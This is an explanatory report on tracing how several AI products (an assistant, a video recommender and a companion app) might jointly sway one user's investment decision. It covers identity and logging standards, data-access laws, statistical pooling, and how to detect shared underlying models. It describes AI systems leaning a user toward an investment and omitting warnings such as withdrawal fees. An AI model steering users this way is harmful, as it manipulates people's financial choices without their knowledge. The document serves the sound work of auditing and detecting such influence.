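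*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a common standard for signing requests. It was published in September 2026 as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. An agent signs each request with a private key and includes a web address where the website can fetch the matching public key and check the signature. If the signature is valid, somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major note that this doesn't establish who operates the agent or whether it is benign, and that the agent can abandon one address and start using another. The protocol covers only requests to websites, so it would label the assistant's search for a video but not the reply that Dana read afterwards.

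Agent cards also exist, but in a narrower form than Chan and colleagues had in mind. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different companies work together. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes the A2A card as a file at a fixed web address that lists an agent's skills, with descriptions and sample requests. Authentication and signatures are both optional. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the protection a baseline rather than a guarantee because it exists only where agents sign. Six of the 30 agents in the index supported A2A, and all six were products for businesses.

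According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), business platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on identity, security and interoperability in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, though their paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, sets no standard itself.

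The framework that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government, published in August 2026, covers logging in more detail. Its recommendations depend on how much governance the agents share. Where one organisation runs every agent, it should log each agent's actions, the messages between agents, the intermediate results and the relevant context. It should also give every instance a lasting identifier linked to a named owner. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires this kind of logging.

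When agents from several organisations interact, each organisation can log only its own side. The framework recommends a shared identity system, a shared log that reveals any tampering, and a signature from each participant on its own part of the log. The signature stops the participant from later disowning an entry, but it can't prove that the recorded action happened.

In open environments, where nobody can impose common rules, even these controls may be missing. Reid and colleagues compare this to website security before Let's Encrypt, a free service that made encryption certificates almost universal. AI agents have no equivalent issuer that everyone trusts.

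Dana's three products are closest to this last case, because their makers have no agreement to share anything. The framework also deals mainly with contact between agents, so a company could follow its logging advice and still have no log field for what Dana saw on screen or how Dana reacted.

### Who made it and what it did to someone

Content provenance is evidence of where a piece of content came from. A watermark can mark an image as AI-generated, and C2PA, an industry standard, attaches verifiable claims about a file's origin. But Chan, Wei and colleagues note that people can strip a file's metadata and may be able to remove a watermark. Only three of the 30 agents in the index supported watermarking for the media they generated.

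Influence provenance traces a belief or choice back through the exposures that may have shaped it. Even good content provenance doesn't do this. A perfect record of who filmed an explainer video and what software edited it would be the same whether Dana watched the video nine times or never. A missing label isn't evidence of influence either, since an unlabelled AI video could have no effect on Dana. To trace influence, the investigator also needs to record Dana's exposure to the video, Dana's response, and Dana's ratings before and after. Even then, the trace contains only possible influences, because Dana's rating could rise after the video without the video causing it.

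Omissions are the hardest part to record, because a label has to be attached to something and an omitted warning leaves no file to label. A recommender's provider could at least keep the list of candidate items, but a chatbot has no such list. If the assistant explained the investment accurately over forty chats but never mentioned the fee for early withdrawal, its logs would contain forty accurate answers and nothing to mark the omission. Similarly, the companion's logs would contain friendly conversation even if it never asked whether Dana could afford a loss.

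An investigator can look for these gaps only by comparing the replies with something outside the log. An independent adviser can list the facts that someone in Dana's position would need, ideally before reading the chats, and the investigator can then check which ones never came up. The investigator can also put Dana's questions to the same system again and see whether the missing fact usually appears, but this requires the same model version and stored memory, and the provider may have retired the model. Neither method can show that the omission mattered, because Dana might already have known about the fee.

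### Which laws open the records

If Dana lives in the European Union, the most useful law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. This can include conclusions the company has drawn, such as a label marking Dana as a keen investor. Article 20, the right to data portability, lets people take their data elsewhere in a machine-readable form, but it covers only data that they provided and that the company processes with their consent or under a contract. European regulators count a viewing history as data the person provided, but not an inferred profile.

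Both rights are in force in December 2026. The Digital Markets Act adds continuous, real-time portability for some of the largest platforms' services, including YouTube, so Dana might not have to rely on occasional exports. Companies may still withhold material to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy. A video company could also argue that the 488 videos it didn't show are not data about Dana, although its predictions of how much Dana would like each one probably are. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might try to use such a rule against an investigation like Dana's.

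The logging duty in the EU's AI Act is unlikely to help. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The delay makes little difference to Dana, because the listed uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, and a general assistant, a video recommender and a companion app would normally fall outside them.

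The Act's disclosure duty does apply to Dana's products. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. But as Chan, Kolt and colleagues observe, someone who knows they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one.

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can separately request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Dana can't use this route to get a personal file, and the companion app is probably too small to be covered. But the data could show how often the video site recommends speculative investments to cautious savers, which would help with the comparison.

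None of these laws requires the three companies to keep compatible records. Dana would have to make three requests and then match up records in three different formats.

### The record as a tool for manipulation

A complete record of what influenced Dana would also show how to influence Dana again, including which arguments worked, at what time of day, in what mood and after how many repetitions. An advertiser, a fraudster or a controlling partner could use it without further research.

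Identifiers carry a similar risk. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that outside parties could track an AI instance from one service to another, much as cookies track people between websites. A long-running assistant could reveal a great deal about its user's preferences. Businesses might then try to make it recommend their products, and political groups might try to use it to affect the user's vote. Chan, Ezell and colleagues add that governments or the companies running the systems could abuse these records for surveillance.

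The companies already have much of this information, but each has only part of it. The video company knows what Dana watched and for how long, and the companion's developer knows what Dana confided. Combining these records makes them useful for attribution but also creates a new danger, so it makes sense to control the combined record most tightly.

If the record were encrypted and kept on Dana's own phone, no company would hold all of it. But somebody could steal the phone or force Dana to unlock it, and Dana could edit the entries, which would weaken them as evidence. Computing a short digital fingerprint of the record each week and leaving it with a third party would partly address the editing problem. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the contents, but if anyone later changes an entry from that week, the altered record's fingerprint won't match the stored one.

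Collecting less also reduces the risk. Since the investigator chose the outcome in advance, they could record the full text of exposures about money and only the time, product and general topic of everything else. The text of the companion's conversations about Dana's family would then stay out of the record. However, the record would also contain only the topic of a conversation about feeling left behind by friends, even though it might have influenced Dana more than anything about returns. Access can also be limited. Chan and colleagues suggest giving people only the detail and records their purpose requires. An outside expert could get weekly totals first and have to justify any request for a particular chat.

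Deleting old entries is the hardest measure to reconcile with this kind of investigation. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out that delayed and diffuse effects may require companies to keep logs for a long time, and Dana's change took six months to appear. If the software deleted everything after 30 days, the records of the early exposures would be gone before anyone noticed the change. A reasonable compromise might be to keep full text for nine months and after that only weekly counts by product and topic. That would leave three months to notice the change and copy what matters. If Dana began to worry about the investment a year later, the counts would still show when each product started returning to it, but not what it said.

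## Testing whether separate systems push in the same direction

The investigator can now use the records to check whether the three products leaned towards the investment, and whether they did so together. This won't explain Dana's extra 24 points, because a product can lean without changing anyone's mind, but it will show whether there is a common push to explain.

### Scoring the direction of an exposure

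The investigator has already chosen the outcome, Dana's willingness to invest. Raters score each exposure from −1 for a strong warning against investing to +1 for strong encouragement, with 0 for anything neutral or irrelevant. They shouldn't know which product or user an item came from. A ranking's score can be the average of its items' scores. On 12 May, Dana's home page had twelve videos. Raters scored the three about the investment 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the nine on other subjects 0, so the page scores 2.4 ÷ 12, or 0.2.

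Rating 10,800 recommendations by hand is impractical. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) measured political slant by giving every video from a channel the same score. This takes little work, but a channel that usually promotes the investment may sometimes post a warning, which would get the same score as the promotions. A language model could rate each item separately, though different models apply different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes disagreed with Anthropic's own graders about political even-handedness, for example by passing a pair of replies although one of them had failed to engage with the request. Using the same grader for Dana's exposures and the comparison material at least applies the same standards to both.

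A score of 0.2 is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as what the same product showed people who started with similar savings and viewing histories. Suppose Dana's home pages averaged 0.20 over the six months, while theirs averaged 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between people. Dana's z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average, is (0.20 − 0.08) ÷ 0.10, or 1.2.

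If the system is an assistant, the investigator can also compare the replies Dana received with replies to neutral requests. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) provides an example of such requests in its panel of 100 recommendation questions, which asks for things like the best asset classes in several wordings. But there may be no single neutral wording. In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wu (2026) asked nine models to rank eight money-like instruments. They ranked Bitcoin around fifth when asked about "reliable money" but near the top when the question involved a crisis. The neutral requests should therefore concern the same kind of decision as Dana's.

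Both comparisons can miss a bias that the assistant shows to everyone. If it is always too optimistic about the investment, the neutral replies will be too optimistic as well, and Dana's z-score will be near zero. This is a realistic worry, since *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) concerns correlated bias among supposedly independent trading signals from language models. It makes sense to report the raw scores too, next to the score that an independent adviser's summary of the investment would get.

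### Pooling three weak signals

Suppose the assistant and the companion also have z-scores of 1.2. A product with no unusual lean would score at least this high by chance about 12% of the time. A company that accepts a 5% false alarm rate would flag only scores of 1.64 or higher, so none of the three companies would notice anything.

Stouffer's method combines the scores by adding them and dividing by the square root of how many there are:

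pooled z = (1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2) ÷ √3 = 3.6 ÷ 1.73 = 2.08

The divisor is √3 because independent errors partly cancel, which makes the standard deviation of the sum √3 rather than 3. Chance would produce a pooled score of 2.08 or more only about 2% of the time. If the errors are correlated, as they might be if two products share a model, this percentage is too low. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the correction in *Combine and Conquer* (2024) reduces the pooled score to 1.64.

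The pooled score would also be 2.08 if one product scored 3.6 and the other two scored zero, but that would mean one product was biased, with no common push. So the investigator also has to look at the separate scores. Fisher's method, which combines the logarithms of the p-values, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for three scores of 1.2 and about 0.003 for one score of 3.6 and two of zero. This fits a rule quoted in *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), that Stouffer's method usually gives the smaller p-value when the separate p-values are similar, and Fisher's when they vary widely. Stouffer's method is therefore better for finding several weak pushes.

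The pooled score also depends on how the investigator weights the products. A common choice when every observation counts equally is to weight each product by the square root of its number of exposures. With 10,800 recommendations, 40 assistant chats and, say, 180 companion conversations, the pooled score would fall to about 1.4, because the recommender would get most of the weight. But a long chat probably matters more than a video title that Dana scrolled past, so equal weights are easier to defend here, provided the investigator chooses them before seeing the scores.

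Pooling of this kind has worked on real hospital data. *Federated Epidemic Surveillance* (Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder, 2023) examined how to detect rises in COVID-19 admissions without hospitals sharing their counts. Each hospital's data was tested separately for a rise, and only the p-values were combined. With the alarm set so that 90% of its alerts matched those from a test on all the counts together, Stouffer's method found 95% of the alerts from that full test, compared with 62% for the largest hospital alone. The study was retrospective, and the hospitals all counted the same thing. Dana's products are harder to compare because their outputs, such as a warm message from a companion and the third video on a home page, are difficult to put on one scale.

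### Accumulating small deviations over time

A single test at the end of six months comes late. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, can raise an alarm earlier by adding up deviations that are each too small to matter. The usual rule is:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's score − slack)

Subtracting a small slack from each week's score stops ordinary variation from building up, and keeping the total from falling below zero stops months of low scores from offsetting a later push. Suppose the pooled scores for four weeks are 0.9, 1.4, 0.2 and 1.6, and the slack is 0.5. The total goes from 0.4 to 1.3, down to 1.0 and up to 2.1, even though no single week's score passes the 1.64 threshold.

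The investigator also chooses the total that triggers an alarm. With a threshold of 5 and a true weekly lean of one standard deviation, the alarm takes about ten weeks on average. If there is no lean, a false alarm occurs about once every 930 weeks, or 18 years. A threshold of 4 shortens the wait to a little over eight weeks but produces a false alarm about every six and a half years.

These figures assume that the weekly scores are independent, and they often won't be. Someone who always got more finance videos than comparable people would score above average every week and eventually set off the alarm even if nothing had changed. Scoring each week against Dana's own first six weeks avoids this, but the chart then can't detect a lean that was present from the start. The baseline may also need resetting when a provider updates its model. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for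 Large Language Models*, recommends treating a person's exchanges with a model as a connected series for such reasons, and warns about optional stopping. An investigator who reruns the ordinary pooled test every week and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. A CUSUM threshold accounts for the repeated checks.

Better scoring may help more than a better chart. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested ways to detect when a language model starts making things up. Most of the improvement over a simple detector came from scoring each token (a word or part of a word) more accurately, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence across tokens. Dana's investigator should probably spend more time on the rating guide than on the slack.

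### The price of testing many topics and many people

The 2% figure applies to one topic chosen in advance. An investigator who checked 100 topics would expect about two to reach a pooled score of 2.08 by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of topics. For 100 topics, the pooled score would have to reach about 3.3, or about 1.9 from each of the three products. Pooling would still help, because a single product tested alone would need a score of 3.3. Dana's three scores of 1.2 would no longer be enough.

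A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Lyu and colleagues call this crucial for tests repeated over time, though their own study uses uncorrected p-values. The investigator can also search the first three months of records for suspicious topics, then test only the most suspicious one on the last three months. The test then uses only half the data, but it needs no correction for the topics the investigator discarded.

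Monitoring many people also produces more false alarms. A CUSUM that gives one person a false alarm every 18 years would give a million people about 1,000 a week. A company could raise the threshold, but then it would miss more people like Dana. It would be better to treat an alarm as a reason to repeat the check on fresh data rather than as a finding to send to the user.

### Who could run the test

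A company that owns several products, as Google does, could start now. But even inside one organisation, separate monitoring can hide a joint pattern. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which customer-service agents keep passing the same cases back and forth while three departments' monitors each find nothing wrong. The pattern becomes obvious only when the company combines their data. A single company would still miss Dana's companion if another firm made it, and it has little reason to look for problems with its own products.

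Three companies could pool their scores without revealing them to one another. Each would split its score of 1.2 into three random numbers that add up to 1.2, keep one, and send one to each of the other two companies. Each would then add the three numbers it held and publish the total. The three totals sum to 3.6, which is all that Stouffer's method needs. Each company could work out the sum of the other two scores, but not either score alone. Cryptographers call this secure multiparty computation. The companies would also need to know that they were scoring the same person. Dana could arrange this by giving all three the same random code.

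The advertising industry already pools exposure data this way. *The Halo Cross-Media Measurement Framework* (2023) describes a system in which media companies encrypt data about who saw a campaign, and separate computers estimate how many different people it reached, and how often, without decrypting any company's data. *Origin announces completion of its Beta trial and begins Expanded Availability rollout*, from the British advertisers' trade body ISBA, reports that a British service built on this framework started with YouTube and scheduled television, and that Meta, TikTok and Amazon would follow. One purpose of this measurement is to avoid showing people the same advert too often.

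So rival companies can combine exposure records when their customers want them to. But Halo wouldn't help Dana in its current form. It assigns exposures to virtual people who don't correspond to real ones, and it adds random noise so that nobody can infer whether a particular person is in the data. It also counts views of a known campaign, whereas Dana's exposures share no advertiser and somebody would have to score the direction in which each one pushes.

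A trial in banking gives some idea of how much a wider view adds. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* used simulated data on 1.8 million accounts to test whether a payment system could help banks find money laundering. Working alone, the banks found 44% of the illicit accounts and the payment system found 39%. The banks found 12% more when they also had the payment system's warnings. Methods trained on confirmed past cases did best, by a wide margin. This is discouraging for Dana's case, because nobody has confirmed cases in which several acceptable products jointly influenced someone.

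A regulator with the legal power could demand scores from every company without relying on their goodwill. It could also collect reports from the public. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes how doctors noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later data showed a raised risk only in younger men. But people can report only what they notice, and Dana noticed nothing. A regulator looking for population-wide patterns might also miss a lean that affected a few thousand cautious savers, because averaging could hide it.

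Researchers with donated records can include any product that the volunteers use, even a companion app too small to interest a regulator. They would miss material that a product ranked too low for the volunteers to see, and they might have too few people like Dana for a good comparison. Access to a company's data would fill some of these gaps. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an audit of the video platform Dailymotion by outsiders who never saw the underlying data. The outsiders wrote their code on mock data, and Dailymotion approved it and let it run on the real records. The audit found that the recommender did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. But it covered only one platform, and Dailymotion could have refused to allow the question. Beers and Toner suggest legislation to deal with such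 refusals.

### When the lean comes from Dana or from the facts

The main objection to all these tests is that three products could all favour the investment because Dana kept asking about it, or because it is a good one. Counting repetitions won't rule out either explanation. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested software that monitors conversations between AI agents, and its behavioural check could not distinguish legitimate repetition from probing.

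An investigator can separate the recommender's influence from Dana's own choices by replaying Dana's viewing history with automated accounts. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had four automated YouTube accounts watch the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the others picked from YouTube's recommendations by simple rules. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real user had. For Dana, an automated account would watch the videos from the first month and then follow the recommendations. If it ended up with more investment videos than Dana watched, the recommender was pushing further than Dana wanted to go. If it ended up with fewer, Dana's own choices were pushing harder toward investment than the recommendations were. The YouTube result concerns politics in 2021 and 2022,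 so it can't be used to predict which outcome Dana's test would produce.

To test the assistant, the investigator can ask Dana's questions again alongside mirrored versions, such as pairing "Why might this suit me?" with "Why might this be wrong for me?" If the replies score +0.4 and −0.4, the assistant is following the slant of the question. If they score +0.4 and −0.1, the average is +0.15, a lean toward the investment that the question's slant doesn't explain. Slanted questions can also bring out a model's own bias. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that OpenAI found its models near-objective on neutral political prompts but moderately biased on emotionally charged ones.

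The facts might justify the remaining +0.15. To find out, the investigator can change the investment's facts while keeping its name, then do the reverse. Wu ran a swap of this kind, and the models' rankings followed the instruments' properties rather than their names. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave models balanced arguments about hypothetical investments to see which way they leaned. Most preferred large companies and contrarian strategies, and they often kept their first judgement when the evidence turned against it. If an assistant praised Dana's investment just as warmly after the investigator doubled its fees, the facts would not explain its lean.

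Real events can test all three products in a similar way. If the investment lost a fifth of its value in the fourth month because of bad news about its finances, a product that responded to the facts should have become less encouraging. The companion probably wouldn't have, since its warmth never depended on the facts.

Removing the effect of Dana's requests can also remove part of the push itself because, as Li and colleagues point out, a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. If Dana asked about the investment once in the first month and twenty times in the sixth, the push may have caused some of the later questions. Measuring Dana's own interest by the first month's requests alone would give a higher estimate of the lean than using all six months' requests. The true value is probably between the two estimates.

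## Checking whether different products share one underlying model

If Dana's questions and the facts about the investment don't fully explain why the products lean the same way, the products may run on the same foundation model, even if they have different names, designs and owners. Agreement between products that share a model is weaker evidence than it looks, and whoever controls that model could correct all of them at once.

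### Three degrees of sharing

Two products share the most when they run on the same foundation model. Each company adds its own instructions, memory and design, so the products can sound very different. But if the model underrates the risk of Dana's investment, both products probably will too. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the model to the assistant's replies and the companion's replies, and from both sets of replies to Dana. The two products can agree without an arrow between them, meaning that neither influences the other.

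Products can also run on different models that learned from overlapping data. Their developers may have collected many of the same web pages, or trained one model on another's output. The shared data then affects both products through separate models. Replacing one model changes only one product, and the new model may have learned from the same data.

In the loosest kind of sharing, two unrelated models read the same sources when they answer. If the assistant and an AI search engine both look up the investment and find an article by its promoter, they may repeat the same claim. This sharing can end suddenly if the promoter takes the article down.

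Dana's own history and the facts about the investment also influence every product. The recommender probably has its own ranking model, so its lean is more likely to come from Dana's history than from a model it shares with the other two.

### Failing together more often than chance predicts

One sign of sharing is that products fail on the same questions. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this, which they call homogenisation:

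homogenisation ratio = observed rate at which all systems fail together ÷ product of their separate failure rates

Independent systems would produce a ratio of 1. In Dana's case, the investigator could have an independent adviser write 200 questions about the investment, such as whether it charges a fee for early withdrawal. The investigator would put them to the assistant, the companion and an AI search engine, since a video recommender can't answer questions. If each system gets 10% wrong, independent systems would all fail on the same 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the questions. If all three actually fail on the same 5% (10 questions), the ratio is 5 / 0.1, or 50. The highest possible ratio here is 100, because the systems can't all fail together on more than the 10% that each gets wrong.

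Small ratios mean little with so few questions. A single joint failure would give a ratio of 5, and independent systems would produce at least one joint failure about 18% of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately, and the firms hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm had made its own ranking, its first choice would often still be available. Under fairly general conditions, that person is better on average than the second name on a shared list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that each firm can have good reason to adopt the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both end up with worse hires than if neither had.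 The result doesn't apply directly to Dana's products, which aren't competing for candidates, but it does show that accuracy can't always make up for lost independence.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether shared components make systems fail the same people. On three datasets used in fairness research, training the systems on the same data reliably increased this homogenisation. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects in tests with CLIP, which handles images, and RoBERTa, which handles text. Much depended on how developers adapted the model, and training a simple classifier on top of an unchanged model led to more homogeneous results than adjusting the model itself. Finding one model behind Dana's assistant and companion would therefore be a reason to test them for common errors, but it would not show that they make any.

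Different models can make the same errors if they were trained on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors that come from random choices during training from errors that come from the data. Training several models separately on one dataset can make them less likely to share the first kind of error. But if the dataset contains nobody from a small group, all the models may fail that group, and generally only more data will help. Similarly, if web text contains few accounts by cautious savers who regretted a speculative investment, many models trained on it could have the same gap.

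Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics have exaggerated the dangers of using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. They doubt that it makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere. Their examples are hiring, lending and criminal justice, where different organisations make decisions about a person. Dana's products advise Dana, who makes the decisions, so their independence matters because Dana may be treating them as separate opinions.

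### How similar today's models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, since each question had three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

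Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture were more alike. More accurate models were also more alike, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A match that close would be a good reason to ask both companies what their products run on.

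Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

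Differences in question difficulty can also raise the homogenisation ratio. Suppose Dana's three systems each fail half of the hardest 20% of questions and none of the rest, so each has an error rate of 10%. Even if their errors on the hard questions were independent, all three would fail on 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%, of the full set. The ratio would be 25 without any shared model or data.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that the correlations earlier researchers had reported between models shrank, and some became slightly negative, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. However, the paper had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When it included only OpenAI models, they hardly seemed correlated, because any question they all failed looked hard. The correlation reappeared when it added models from other companies. An investigator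 should therefore test Dana's products alongside a varied set of models, and preferably give the same questions to some people.

Open-ended answers are harder to compare because there is no answer key. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of them. They used software to score how close the answers were in meaning, and the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a Chinese model and an American one both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on synthetic text as possible causes but leave the question open.

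For comparison, the original study gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was very low. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common. They found a typical similarity of about 70% between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Some excess similarity remained, because the original study's answers to the same request passed 80% two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison. The models' most common metaphor for time was a river, which people have used since Heraclitus. By the same reasoning, two products that both call Dana's investment "a chance to get in early" have merely used the same cliché.

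A study of 67 models shows how a faulty answer key can make models seem to share a failure. In June, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reported that every model had failed the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, over twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. In September, a correction on the project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), attributed all 17 of these failures to evaluation errors (16 grading defects and one truncated answer), reducing the count to zero out of 330. Similarly, if Dana's adviser lists an abolished withdrawal fee in the answer key, all three systems will be marked wrong for answering that question correctly. Someone should read every joint failure before calculating a ratio.

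The correction doesn't affect the study's mathematical point that correlations between pairs of systems don't determine how often all the systems fail together. Suppose three products each omit the withdrawal fee in half of their answers, and any two omit it together a quarter of the time, as independent products would. If the third product omits the fee only when exactly one of the others does, all three never omit it together. If it omits the fee only when the other two both omit it or both mention it, all three omit it together a quarter of the time. The rates for each pair are the same in both cases, so the investigator needs to count the joint failures directly.

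### What a second opinion is worth

If several systems tend to make the same errors, asking all of them provides less information than their number suggests. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much less:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of systems and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five systems with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more systems with the same correlation raises the effective number only slightly, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 1.7 here.

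Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

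Correlation between advisers can greatly increase the chance that they are all wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one in 20 million questions. When the variables that determined their answers had a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong on about 1.5% of questions.

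An obvious remedy is to get the second opinion from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models whose internal workings they could inspect. They give a formula for how often two systems both accept a false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

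With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. If two systems each accept 10% of false claims, the formula gives a joint error of 4.2% at the higher correlation and 3.3% at the lower one. If the second system made half as many errors, the joint error would fall further, to about 2.9%, even at a correlation of 0.36. In the actual tests, changing families reduced joint errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and increased them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Dana would probably gain more from a more accurate second opinion than from one from a different brand.

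In the pooled test of the three products' direction, a correlation of 0.3 reduced the z of 2.08 to 1.64. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 2.08 / √(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.47. Chance would produce a score that high about 7% of the time, so the result no longer passes the 5% test. If only the assistant and the companion were correlated at 0.5, the score would be 1.80 and would still pass.

For the pooled test, ρ is the correlation between the products' scores among people with no unusual lean. The investigator can estimate it from the comparison users' records but can't take it directly from the studies of exam questions. A lower pooled score means that the products' agreement is less surprising, not that they influenced Dana less. A shared model might explain both the agreement and the influence.

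### Counting one opinion twice

Correlation neglect is treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration.

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that the investment is sound, and the assistant is twice as likely to endorse a sound investment as an unsound one. The assistant's endorsement should raise her estimate to 67%, and an independent, equally reliable endorsement from the companion should raise it to 80%. But if the companion runs on the same model and would always give the same verdict, its endorsement adds no evidence, and Dana should stay at 67% rather than count one opinion twice.

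People do mistake repeated information for independent evidence. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann had participants estimate an unknown number from several reports, some of which partly repeated the same information. Many participants didn't allow for the repetition, so their estimates were too extreme. Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found something similar with news articles in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). People were as confident in a conclusion when all the articles supporting it relied on one original source as when the articles relied on several, even immediately after saying that several independent sources would be more believable.

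Neither experiment involved AI products, and the mistake may be easier to make with them. A reader can notice that four articles cite the same report, but Dana has no such clue that two apps share a model. Telling Dana that they do might not help much, because participants in the news experiments made little use of a principle they had just endorsed.

Dana's own views can also be counted twice. If Dana tells the companion that the investment looks promising and the companion agrees, much of that agreement may only be Dana's own opinion repeated back. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models mathematically what happens when an AI's evidence overlaps with a person's. In the model, a weak AI can make the person less accurate, because double-counting does more harm than the AI's little new information does good. People in that situation do better if they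 trust the AI less than its accuracy would justify. The model doesn't show how often real users are in that situation, but it gives Dana a reason to check whether a second opinion draws on any information Dana lacks.

### How to find a hidden common model

The easiest method is to ask the company, which may already name its model supplier in its product documentation or privacy policy. If Dana lives in the EU, the GDPR also gives them a right to find out who receives their personal data, and the European Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that companies must normally identify the actual recipients. If the companion's developer sends Dana's chats to a model company, the developer should name that company in its answer. Dana would learn nothing about the model from this request if the developer runs a freely available one on its own computers. They also may not learn which of a supplier's models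 the companion used in a given month.

Fingerprinting tries to identify a model from its characteristic behaviour. *AdaptPrint* (2026) explains that a fingerprint comes from features the model already has, whereas a watermark is usually added deliberately by a developer. An investigator who suspects a particular model can ask questions designed to identify it, which *FLIPS* (2026) calls targeted fingerprinting.

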